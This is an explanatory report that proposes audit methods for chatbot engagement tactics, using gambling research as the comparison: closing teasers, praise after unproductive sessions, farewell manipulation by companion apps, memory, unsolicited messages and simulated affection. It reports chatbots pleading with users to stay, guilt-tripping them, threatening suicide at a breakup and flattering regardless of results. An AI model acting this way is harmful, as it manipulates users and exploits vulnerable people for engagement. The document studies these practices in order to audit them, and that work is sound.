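For code, calculations and drafts, an almost-right answer is probably real progress most of the time, because the user can point out the fault and the chatbot can correct it. Near misses are more plausible with generated pictures, where a new version may fix the colour of the coat but also change the face. Each attempt is then close to a new random draw.

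The wording around a failure may also matter. Grant and Provost (2025), in *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, trained 24 recreational gamblers to associate near misses with either "loss" or "almost". Eye-tracking showed that the "loss" group then paid less attention to near misses. The study was small and didn't test whether anyone stopped playing sooner, but it is a reason to record whether a chatbot calls a program that fails its tests broken or almost there.

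### Closing teasers

After answering a question about job applications, a chatbot might add that most applicants make one fatal mistake and ask whether the user wants to know what it is. This teaser withholds information to get the user to send another message. It resembles a television cliffhanger more than a near miss, because the user only has to say yes to get an answer.

Nevada's objection to Universal's machines is a closer fit. Those machines settled the outcome first, and their software then separately determined how to present it. A chatbot does something similar if it could have named the mistake in its first reply but leaves it out to get a response. The comparison is limited because a language model composes its text as it goes, so the "fatal mistake" in the teaser may not exist until the user asks for it.

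Many closing offers are harmless. An offer to turn a list into a table tells users what they would get, and a short answer with an offer of more detail can save them time. Raters can separate these from teasers by marking an ending as a teaser only if it hints at a specific fact without stating it and that fact belongs in an answer to the original question. The auditor then accepts every teaser and checks whether the next reply contains the missing fact. The audit can report a rate, as Ontario did with jackpot symbols, by giving the number of teasers per hundred replies and the share that led to nothing useful.

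To measure the effect of teasers, a company could remove them for a random half of its users. It could then compare how many messages people in each group need to get a complete answer, and how often they stay past the time they had planned to stop. These measures matter more than the total number of messages, because a higher total among users who still see teasers would show only that they are more engaged. Gambling experiments can't replace this test because a slot machine player, unlike a chatbot user, can't get the missing piece by asking for it.

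### Cut-off replies and blurred pictures

Some apps cut a reply short or blur a picture until the user pays. Joshi and colleagues include blurred pictures among their 37 dark patterns. These tactics are weak candidates for near misses, even if they raise revenue, because paying removes the blur every time, whereas another spin of a slot machine usually loses. They do resemble a jackpot symbol just off the payline, in that the user can see that there is a reward but can't have it.

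The preview of a paid picture can still be deceptive. The auditor should buy a sample of pictures and check that each one matches its preview and the character's description. If the pictures vary so much that users can't tell which are worth the money, the purchase is a gamble, and the auditor should test it as an unpredictable reward. A reply that stops at a length limit does not raise these concerns if a free button reliably completes it.

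### Praise after an unproductive session

With a chatbot, the stake is mostly time. Someone who spends an hour getting two paragraphs they could have written alone in twenty minutes has lost forty minutes. If the chatbot calls this fantastic progress, the session resembles a loss disguised as a win, because the chatbot is celebrating a result worth less than the time spent on it.

Praise can also be accurate and welcome. A slot machine's jingle misleads because it plays after both real wins and disguised losses, so the auditor should compare praise in sessions that achieved the user's goal with praise in sessions that did not. If the chatbot is equally enthusiastic in both, users cannot judge from its praise how well they are doing. To test whether the praise misleads anyone, researchers could follow Scarfe and colleagues and change only the feedback, giving half the users a plain account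 of what is finished and what is not. Both groups would then estimate what they had achieved.

A 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, showed how wrong such estimates can be. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The trial did not vary praise, so it can't show that flattery caused the error. The programmers may have misjudged the time because they found the work less tiring with AI.

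METR did not find the slowdown again in a second experiment, which it began in August 2025 and reported on in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. An auditor who uses the same method should therefore ask participants for all their upcoming work before the random draw, and record any task they refuse to do without AI.

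## Testing for lost time cues and obstacles to leaving

A stopping cue is anything that prompts a person to notice the time or end a session, such as a clock or the bottom of a page. Casinos and slot machines have few of them, and chatbots can lack them too. Some companion chatbots also respond to a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay.

### Stopping cues in casinos

Many casino floors have no clocks or windows, so they look the same at noon and midnight. On slot machines, one game follows another within seconds, and players bet credits shown on a meter instead of handing over cash each time. With automatic play, the machine starts each new spin, so a player has to act to stop but not to continue.

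Evidence on how the design of a gambling room affects play is thin. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level*, a review of earlier reviews, links missing windows and low light to continued play, mainly among people who already gamble, but calls for more research. On-screen clocks helped players keep track of time and stay within the limits they wanted, but did not shorten sessions or reduce spending, and few players used them.

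*The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* describes an experiment in which players found faster machines more exciting and preferred them. They played more games on the fast machines but did not spend significantly more. Showing dollars instead of credits did not significantly affect excitement or preference, although this doesn't settle whether credits make losses harder to notice.

Pauses may have the most effect on the people at greatest risk. *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal* cites experiments by Corr and Thompson in which problem gamblers who had to wait five seconds between bets persisted no longer than other people. It is unclear whether the pause gave them time to think or just made the game less enjoyable.

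Many gamblers lose track of time. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* treats this as part of dissociation, a state of detachment much like the machine zone that Schüll's gamblers described, and as a possible reason people exceed limits they set beforehand. In a survey of 280 video gamers, cited in *An Ecological Approach to Prospective and Retrospective Timing of Long Durations*, 82% also said they often or always lost track of time while playing. For many, that was one of the reasons they played, so an auditor can't assume that every lost hour is unwelcome. The survey did not check the gamers' impressions against a clock.

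### How a conversation differs from a feed

Endless scroll and autoplay both remove stopping cues from apps. Autoplay starts the next video when the last one ends, so the session continues unless the user stops it, as with a slot machine on automatic play.

A chatbot normally waits for the user to reply. Joshi and colleagues note that chatbots are less passive than such feeds because the user has to take part. They are also slower than the Ontario video slot machines, which allow 1,200 spins an hour. Someone who needs 30 seconds to read a reply and type the next message gets through 120 turns in that time. Each turn includes a pause much longer than Corr and Thompson's five seconds, though a person who is busy composing a message may not use it to consider stopping.

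A chat about a job application can end when the application is finished, but a chat about someone's evening has no natural stopping point. Many people also feel that it is rude to leave a question unanswered, so a chatbot's questions can keep them in a conversation in a way that a video can't. Suggested replies that users can tap and a voice mode that keeps listening both make it easier to continue. An auditor should test these features separately from typed chat.

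### Follow-up questions

Joshi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Claude frequently end their replies with follow-up questions or suggestions for next steps. When the researchers asked about furniture for a feng shui design, both chatbots requested the home's layout and measurements, details of any existing furniture, and the budget. Those answers could improve the advice, but the researchers also saw a privacy risk in requesting so much information.

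Questions are harder to justify when the conversation has reached a natural end. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots; 13 also shared extracts from their chats. Participants described companions that ended every turn with a question. When one man who had felt down told his companion that its words had helped, it asked him to say more about the feeling and whether it was "a soft warmth, or just relief". Another participant's companion, which ran on ChatGPT, asked him as he left for school to tell it that night how it all went.

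Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and approached people who had posted about their relationships, so the study can't show how common this behaviour is. But it does seem to vary between products. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversations and estimated how each chatbot responded to vulnerable users. Replika consistently asked questions, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. A question may well be the kinder reply to someone who is grieving, so an auditor has to judge whether the question serves the user.

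### The farewell study

When a user says goodbye, the company can tell that they intend to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what companion apps do with that information. According to Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set. On some apps, more than half did so after longer conversations.

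The researchers tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a mental health and wellness app. The 1,200 goodbyes were scripted, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". A GPT model played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they chose popular characters at random.

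Two people then checked each reply for emotional manipulation. The analysis left out the few replies they disagreed on. The last column below gives a plausible range for the true rate, calculated from the paper's counts.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | 52–66% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% | 50–64% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% | 25–38% |
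| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% | 21–33% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | 9–19% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | 0–2% |

Joshi and colleagues give the overall rate as 37%, which matches the paper's count of 374 out of 1,000 replies but leaves out Flourish. Including Flourish would lower the rate to 31%. Joshi and colleagues name Replika and Character.AI as examples, but both were below the average, which PolyBuzz and Talkie raised. They also write that 21% of the responses implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot, but the paper's figure is 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps. The paper's closing discussion overstates the manipulative share as "nearly half".

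The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Some replies used more than one, so the shares in the next table add up to more than 100%. The last two columns come from an experiment on five of the tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds spent after goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
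| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
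| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | None | 0.23 | 16 |

These tactics differ greatly in severity, and an audit that gives only a total would hide this. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" and mean nothing by it, whereas a character that grabs the user's arm is refusing to let them go. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show how many of the milder replies go beyond ordinary politeness.

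### What happened after goodbye

For the experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot named Jessie. The software then told them to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics, assigned at random. After that, they could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. People stayed longer and sent more messages after all five tactics than after the neutral goodbye. (Harvard's article attributes this result to all six, but the experiment did not include ignoring the goodbye.)

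Joshi and colleagues report that the tactics increased engagement after goodbye by up to 14 times, but this is accurate only for the number of messages sent in response to the fear-of-missing-out tactic. Those participants sent 3.60 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The same tactic increased time by about five times, or 82 seconds. The multiples are large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye did almost nothing afterwards. Participants also had to send at least one message to find out what the "one more thing" was.

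The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, often politely. One participant assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Some of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying to leave.

Participants also rated how they had felt just after the chatbot's farewell. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time. This pattern is consistent with people sending short, annoyed replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the increases.

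In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out message raised curiosity after a 15-minute chat from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale. Enjoyment was 57 with the message and 58 without it. The message worked about as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, compares the effect to endless scroll, where people keep going to find out what comes next even if it doesn't feel good. The message kept people chatting without making the conversation more enjoyable, but the enjoyment scores don't show that they disliked it. The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence that the messages prolong chats, because the researchers assigned the messages at random but not the feelings.

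### Consequences for companies and limits of the study

De Freitas and colleagues also asked 1,137 people to read a short exchange from a fictional app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using such an app averaged 74 after the restraint message and 70 after the neglect message, compared with 46 after a neutral one. It averaged 43 after the fear-of-missing-out message, not significantly different from neutral. The tactic that prolonged chats most therefore seems to carry the least commercial risk, although readers did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

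Harvard's article quotes De Freitas's advice that apps that profit from engagement should seriously consider whether to keep using these tactics, but it includes no response from the companies. The study could not determine whether the replies came from written instructions or from training. An auditor should therefore ask the company whether anyone wrote instructions about goodbyes and whether it measures what users do after saying goodbye.

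The rates describe the apps as they were in 2025. Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (October 2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy and was seeking a buyer, though the platform was still running. A new owner could change how the platform's characters behave, so any audit needs new data.

A more important limit for judging compulsion is that Jessie's users said goodbye because the software told them to, not because they wanted to stop. They were all adults and had little history with the chatbot. They received a flat fee, which gave them some reason to leave promptly and may have made the effects smaller than among real users. The researchers call for studies of teenagers and of long-term, repeated exposure.

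### An audit of 100 goodbyes

An auditor can repeat the first part of the study in a few days. The script should cover the product's default character and many popular ones, because 100 replies from the same few characters would make the result look more certain than it is. Half the chats might be short and half long. The goodbyes should vary, with some giving a reason, such as needing to sleep. Every chat should start from a new account or an empty memory, and the auditor should save the full text.

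Two raters then code each reply independently. They need written definitions and examples, including some of acceptable replies. "Sleep well, talk soon" is acceptable, and so is a reply that finishes something the user asked for. In a test dialogue in *CompanionSafe* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave a departing user the receipt they had requested and did nothing to delay them.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that rater A marks 34 of the 100 replies as manipulative and rater B marks 32, with 28 marked by both. They also agree that 62 replies are acceptable, so they agree on 90 in total. Raters who marked replies at random at these rates would agree on about 56% (0.34 × 0.32 + 0.66 × 0.68). A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much better than chance the raters did:

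(0.90 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) = 0.77

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A score of 0.77 is good enough to proceed, but the ten disagreements are worth reviewing because they may reveal a vague definition. A third person settles them and finds three to be manipulative, which brings the total to 31. The audit should report a rate of 31%, with a plausible range of 23% to 41% (a 95% interval by the Wilson method, which most statistics software includes). Even if none of the 100 replies were manipulative, the true rate could be almost 4%.

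The report should also give how many replies use each tactic. If 25 of the 31 replies are something like "so soon?", the product has a milder problem than one with 25 threats or refusals. To measure persistence, the script can repeat each goodbye and count how many it takes to get a plain farewell. The user can always close the app, so the obstacle is social, but it may still be hard to ignore.

To estimate what share of sessions are affected, the auditor needs to know how often users say goodbye. If users say goodbye in 20% of sessions and 31% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, about 6% of sessions are affected (0.20 × 0.31). This assumes that real goodbyes get manipulative replies as often as scripted ones do.

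Auditors should run a separate test for leaving for good, in which the user announces a breakup or says they will delete the app. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her Replika companion that she was about to delete it, and its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another tried to break up with a user-made character on Character.AI, and the character threatened suicide. Such cases may be rare, but an auditor should report each one individually. Only trained testers should run these scripts, never volunteers who are attached to the character.

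### Checking clocks and closing questions

To check for time cues, the auditor uses the product for an hour on a phone and on a computer and notes whether the screen shows when the session began or how long it has lasted. Message timestamps help only if the user can see them without tapping. A full-screen or voice mode may hide the phone's clock. A reminder that the user is talking to software, which many American bills would require, counts as a time cue only if it also gives the time.

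A missing clock matters only if people stay longer than they planned, so the next step is to ask users when they intend to stop. *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions* describes gambling machines in Quebec that make players either choose a limit of 15, 30, 45 or 60 minutes or cash out. A company could ask chatbot users to choose a limit too, show a session clock to a random half of them, and ask everyone afterwards to estimate how long they stayed. It could then check whether the clock improved those estimates and reduced the time people spent beyond their limits.

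To test closing questions, the auditor gives the chatbot 100 ordinary tasks and has two raters classify how each reply ends. A question is needed if the chatbot can't do the task well without the answer, and unneeded if the task is complete and the answer would only keep the conversation going. The raters count offers of specific further help separately. If 70 replies end in questions but only 20 of those questions are unneeded, the audit should report that 20% of replies end in unneeded questions.

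The script then sends "Thanks, that's all I needed" and records whether the chatbot asks another question. This is the clearest case because the user has said the task is finished. Companion chatbots need a different version, since their users often want to be asked about their day. For these chatbots, the raters should look only at replies sent after the user has signalled a wish to stop. A company could measure the effect of those questions with the same randomised test as for teasers.

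## Examining memory, proactive messages and affectionate personas

Casinos and bookmakers also use methods outside the game to keep people gambling. They record what each customer does, write to those who stay away, and assign staff to befriend the ones who spend most. Chatbots have features that resemble all three. Persistent memory is information about a user that a chatbot keeps and uses in later conversations. A proactive message is one the chatbot sends without being asked. A persona is the consistent character, tone and apparent feelings that the chatbot presents.

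### Loyalty schemes and VIP hosts

A casino loyalty card links each session to a name, so the casino can decide what to offer each player next. An online bookmaker doesn't need a card because every bet already goes through an account. Loyalty programmes reward repeated spending, and *Impact of Wagering Inducements on the Gambling Behaviors, Cognitions, and Emotions* explains that the rewards are meant to reinforce it in the long term.

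Customers of the American bookmaker FanDuel earn five points for every dollar they pay in contest entry fees and need 600,000 points for VIP status, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FanDuel sent a personal message from Phillies star Bryce Harper* (2026). Reaching that status therefore takes $120,000 in fees. The points expire after a year of inactivity.

The article follows Terry Thompson, who started betting with FanDuel in 2020 and got a VIP host the next year. She texted him about the Philadelphia Eagles, restaurants, travel and family. After he lost heavily in December 2022, she asked whether they would take a little break until the New Year, and he said he would try. A few weeks later she offered him two Super Bowl tickets. In November 2024 he received a video in which the baseball star Bryce Harper greeted him by name and mentioned the host's request. In all, Thompson bet $18.5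 million with FanDuel and lost $1.5 million.

A non-profit sued FanDuel and its rival DraftKings in March 2026 on behalf of Thompson and another gambler. The suit accuses five hosts of feigning friendship, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawsuit accuses FanDuel, DraftKings, and the NFL* (2026). It also alleges that a DraftKings host kept contacting the second man after he had joined Pennsylvania's self-exclusion list, which people use to bar themselves from gambling. These allegations are unproven, and neither company answered the newspaper's requests for comment. Customers qualify for a host by betting heavily, so Thompson must have been doing so before he had one, and his case can't show how much the friendship added to his gambling.

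In August 2026 a senator and two members of the House of Representatives asked FanDuel to end the programme. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), they asked whether FanDuel aims VIP offers at customers who seem to be cutting back, and whether it trains managers to form personal relationships to encourage gambling. An auditor can ask a chatbot company the same two questions about chatbot use instead of gambling.

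### What these practices do to gamblers

British figures show how much a bookmaker can depend on a few customers. Data held by the regulator, the Gambling Commission, in early 2020 covered nine operators, one of which took 83% of its deposits from the 2% of customers it classed as VIPs. Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers* adds that the regulator thought about 3,760 of 47,000 VIPs (8%) were likely to be problem gamblers. SBC News (2020) pointed out that this rate came from the small sample of VIPs who had taken a screening test.

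Later that year the regulator began requiring operators to check that customers could afford their gambling before making them VIPs, among other conditions, as Racing Post's *Gambling Commission issues final warning to industry over VIP schemes* reported. Before the change, 22 operators in the regulator's sample had 42,349 VIPs between them. Afterwards, 18 operators had 1,711, falling to 1,616 by 2023–24, according to the Gambling Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP Scheme Monitoring*. One operator had 22,000 of the original VIPs, so its decisions could account for much of the fall. The Gambling Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP scheme monitoring report* says that VIP schemes now contribute less often to the problems the regulator investigates. Neither Commission document shows whether the former VIPs gambled less.

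The evidence on marketing messages is better. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026), Matthew Rockloff and colleagues recruited 227 regular sports and race bettors in Australia who were willing in principle to stop receiving offers by email, text and push notification. The researchers randomly assigned some to opt out with every bookmaker they used and the rest to carry on as before. Everyone then answered a survey every 48 hours for two weeks. The opt-out group placed 23% fewer bets, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms, such as distress about their gambling.

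The bettors reported their own gambling and knew which group they were in, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The groups were also uneven, with 96 people opting out and 131 not. If some people assigned to opt out never did and left the study, those who remained may have been unusually keen to cut down. But the result points in the same direction as earlier work for Gambling Research Australia (2024), which found across 4,020 observations that betting, spending and harm all rose with each additional message. By itself, that earlier pattern could arise because bookmakers send the most messages to the people who bet most.

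In the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm*, a former gambler says he would get a free bet if he hadn't gambled for a few days. The trial tested all direct marketing together, so the effect of such messages can't be separated from that of routine ones. It also didn't test the effect of hosts.

In a British court case about player tracking, a recovering gambler alleged that Sky Betting and Gaming had used extensive data about him to send personalised marketing that fuelled his addiction, as the Court of Appeal's *RTM (Respondent/Claimant) v Bonne Terre Limited and another (Appellants/Defendants)* explains. He won in the High Court in January 2025, but the Court of Appeal set that decision aside in *RTM v Bonne Terre* (2026) and sent the case back. Auditors should therefore be careful not to treat the 2025 ruling as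 a standing finding against the company.

### Two inspections of companion apps

In late 2025, two research teams inspected companion apps by using them as a new customer would. In the first study, *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) began with a list of more than 130 apps, including search results from the Irish and UK Google Play stores. They chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulating a relationship with a customisable character.

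One researcher followed a script through each app in three rounds. The first covered signing up, the second everything available without payment, and the third buying and cancelling a subscription. In the last two rounds, two researchers independently reviewed each app's recording, noting dark patterns and anything that made the character seem human, then met to merge their notes.

| App | Dark patterns noted | Human-like features noted | Relationship levels | Daily log-in reward |
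|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 63 | 51 | Yes | Yes |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | No | No |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | No | No |

The dark-pattern column adds up three categories from the paper. The totals are a poor way to rank the apps, because a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X counts as much as something far more serious, and researchers have more to note in an app with more screens. The pairs also disagreed about 12% of the patterns in the most open-ended category, often over whether ordinary marketing had become manipulation. The table shows that all five apps had many dark patterns and that they differed much more in how human their characters seemed.

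The second study, *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026), covered more apps in less depth. The team searched Apple's and Google's app stores for AI companions, girlfriends and boyfriends, and identified 489 apps. One researcher then walked through 30 of them: the ten with the most reviews, ten picked at random from the rest of the top 10%, and ten from the remaining 90%. Each chat used the same nine messages, most drawn from real conversations with chatbots.

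Twelve of the 30 apps had levels that users could raise, for example by interacting more with a character. Six gave in-app currency for watching advertisements, and three gave it for time spent in the app. One of these three, Anna AI Sweetheart, gave users a "gem" for every five minutes. When the researcher tried to leave a chat, two apps displayed a plea from the character suggesting that it would be cruel to go.

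Twelve out of 30 is 40%, but that isn't an estimate for all companion apps, because the sample deliberately included more of the popular ones. Seven of the ten most-reviewed apps had levels, compared with two and three in the other groups. Weighting each group by its approximate size in the market gives about 30%:

(7 + 0.2 × 39 + 0.3 × 440) ÷ 489 = 0.30

Even this figure is very uncertain because it depends mostly on the last ten apps, and three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. The popular apps matter more to an auditor who cares about how many people encounter levels.

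Both studies show that the features exist, but they did not measure the effects on users. They also describe a new user's experience, before a character has had months to accumulate memories.

### How a chatbot remembers

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It responds only to the text that the program gives it, so a chatbot with persistent memory has to store information elsewhere and add it to that text. There are two common ways to do this, and many products use both.

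With saved facts, the software records details from a chat as short notes, such as "vegetarian" or "has a sister named Ana". It adds these notes to the start of each new conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Users can often view and delete them in the settings.

With retrieval, the program stores past chats and looks up the relevant parts. It splits the chats into passages, and a second model converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When the user writes a new message, the program converts the message too, compares its embedding with the stored ones and adds the closest passages to the text the chatbot receives.

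Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the comparison. Suppose the message "I'm dreading tomorrow" becomes (0.8, 0.6), an old passage about a court hearing is (0.6, 0.8), and one about pasta is (0.6, −0.8). The program multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

- Court hearing: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Pasta: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = 0

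On this scale, 1 means the closest possible match and 0 means no similarity. The program therefore gives the chatbot the passage about the hearing, and the chatbot can ask whether the user is worried about it. The user may feel that they are talking to someone who has been thinking about them.

OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from saved facts to past chats in April 2025, and Google gave Gemini a similar feature that August. Both companies generally turned the feature on by default, though this varied by country and type of account. An auditor should check the current setting on a new account in each country where the product is sold. It is also worth deleting a saved fact and asking about it in a new chat, because the chatbot may still retrieve the conversation where the user mentioned it.

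Companion apps also sell memory as part of the relationship. Rauh and colleagues found claims of "infinite" memory and judged them misleading. In Paradot, a message told the user that the character was forming memories, but tapping through to see them led to an offer of a paid upgrade. In Replika, the character keeps a diary of what it supposedly did and thought while the user was away.

### The cost of leaving

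Memory makes a chatbot more useful the longer someone uses it. A person with a chronic illness doesn't have to list their medicines again, and a novelist doesn't have to reintroduce the characters. Memory can also help with safety. If a user mentions losing a job on Monday and giving away a beloved dog on Thursday, only a chatbot that remembers Monday's conversation could connect the two and ask whether the person is all right.

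Memory also makes it harder to switch products, because a rival starts without the user's history. It resembles FanDuel's points, which customers build up over time and can't spend anywhere else. But the points are only a reward for betting, whereas a good memory improves the service itself. Proposals in the EU would limit memory for minors.

An auditor can measure how hard it is to switch chatbots by asking long-standing users to move to a rival for two weeks. Half take an exported copy of their saved facts and half start from scratch. If the first group is soon satisfied, switching is easy as long as the company offers an export. If both groups remain unhappy, they may miss something an export can't include, such as the old chatbot's manner or a shared history.

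People who leave may also lose control of what they told the chatbot. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes small companion sites, many with a single developer, who can see private chats. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, warns that Character.AI's bankruptcy could lead to the sale of its users' conversations. An audit should therefore check whether closing an account deletes the chatbot's memory or only hides it.

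The most worrying use of memory would be to bring up a user's troubles to keep the user from leaving. Joshi and colleagues knew of no company that targets vulnerable moments, but an auditor can check for this with two sets of test accounts. The auditor tells the chatbot about a recent bereavement from one set and about a kitchen renovation from the other. A week later, the auditor tells it from both sets that the user is cancelling. If the chatbot raises the bereavement as a reason to stay, that is close to the conduct the lawsuit alleges against VIP hosts.

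### Messages that nobody asked for

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked documents about chatbots that people could create with Meta's AI Studio. Meta was training these chatbots to message users first. Under the documents' rules, a chatbot could do so only if the user had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and it would stop if its first follow-up got no reply.

That September, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing, initially for subscribers on its most expensive individual plan. It does research overnight using the person's past chats, their feedback and, if they agree, their email and calendar. In the morning it shows a short set of cards, ending with a message that there are no more for the day. The briefing gives people a reason to open the app every day, but the closing message is a stopping cue, which most feeds lack.

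Companion apps can be much more persistent. Rauh and colleagues received dozens of notifications a day from Linky, most of them suggestive. Some appeared to come from other people and some from AI characters, and the app didn't make clear which were which. To turn the notifications off, the user had to find at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for allowing notifications. Brigham and colleagues also found apps whose notifications looked like messages from the character, urging the user to return.

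| Product | What sets off a message | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI Studio characters (2025) | Five or more messages from the user in 14 days | One follow-up, then silence unless the user replies |
| ChatGPT Pulse (2025) | A new morning | A few cards, with a clear end |
| Linky (November 2025) | Not disclosed | None apparent, at dozens a day |

A company can change such rules at any time, so the 2025 descriptions can't be relied on for current products. To find the current rules, an auditor can set up test accounts, chat for a while and then stop. Rauh and colleagues recorded notifications after 4 and 25 hours. Checking again after three days, two weeks and a month would reveal messages aimed at lapsed users. Stopping after a different number of messages on each account can reveal thresholds like Meta's. For each message the product sends, the auditor records when it arrived,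 who it seemed to come from and whether it contained anything the user had requested.

The content of proactive messages matters because not all of them are lures. A reminder to take medicine, set by the user, does what the user intended, while "I've been thinking about you" may just be the output of a timer. There is a precedent for treating such messages as deceptive. Chen and Hiniker recount how dating services notified people that someone liked them, in order to bring them back or sell subscriptions. Match Group, one of these companies, is now subject to a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission that restricts deceptive advertising.

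The comparison with gambling is closest for messages to people who have stopped using a product. Bookmakers and chatbot companies both know that the person has been away and choose that moment to write. The Australian trial is good reason to test turning off chatbot notifications, but the effect may not be as large, because a bookmaker's free bet has a cash value and a chatbot's message offers only conversation.

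### Simulated affection, jealousy and need

Most people who confide in a chatbot know it is software, yet they respond to it socially. In experiments in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate it. People gave kinder ratings when that computer asked for their opinion than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, summarises decades of such research. People apply rules of politeness to computers and answer a machine's "confession" with one of their own. They often don't notice they are doing this, and deny it when asked.

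Hiniker and colleagues explain this as habit. Without much thought, people keep relationships going by returning favours, patching up quarrels and gradually revealing more about themselves. A program that gives the right cues can trigger the same behaviour. When a design uses these habits to serve the product against the user's interests, the researchers call it a relationship-based deceptive pattern.

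Their examples come from interviews and chat extracts from people in romantic relationships with AI, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's own test conversations on Character.AI. They show several kinds of simulated feeling:

- *Affection.* ChatGPT told one user that it wished it could reach through the screen and hug them. Chatbots also treat ordinary remarks as daring confessions and then assure the user that such confessions are welcome, which imitates the way that people become close.
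- *Jealousy.* Users described companions that accused them of not really loving them, or of being secretly interested in someone else. One person noticed that arguments quickly used up the free message limit.
- *Need.* One user's companion would interrupt a cheerful chat with pleas not to be abandoned. Sometimes the user comforted it and sometimes pressed "regenerate", but then felt bad about seeming to erase what it had said.

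The last example shows why an auditor shouldn't examine features in isolation. Here the regenerate button also made the user feel guilty.

These examples come from a position paper, so they can't show how common the behaviour is. An affectionate persona can also appear without being designed. One woman in the research, who used Claude for everyday tasks, asked it for an essay, and it added acknowledgements thanking its "human romantic partner". She took this as a confession, asked the chatbot about it, and began a relationship with it. General-purpose chatbots therefore need testing too, even if their companies never intended them to be companions.

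Levels and affection scores, by contrast, are always designed. The app's code awards points for certain actions ("relationship points" in Paradot) and unlocks something at each threshold. In Linky, Paradot and Replika, levels track the user's relationship with a character, and reaching a new level can unlock more intimacy. Levels express a vague feeling of closeness as a number and give the user a next target. They are as predictable as a streak if the user can see the rules, but Rauh and colleagues found that Paradot could raise the level suddenly without an explanation.

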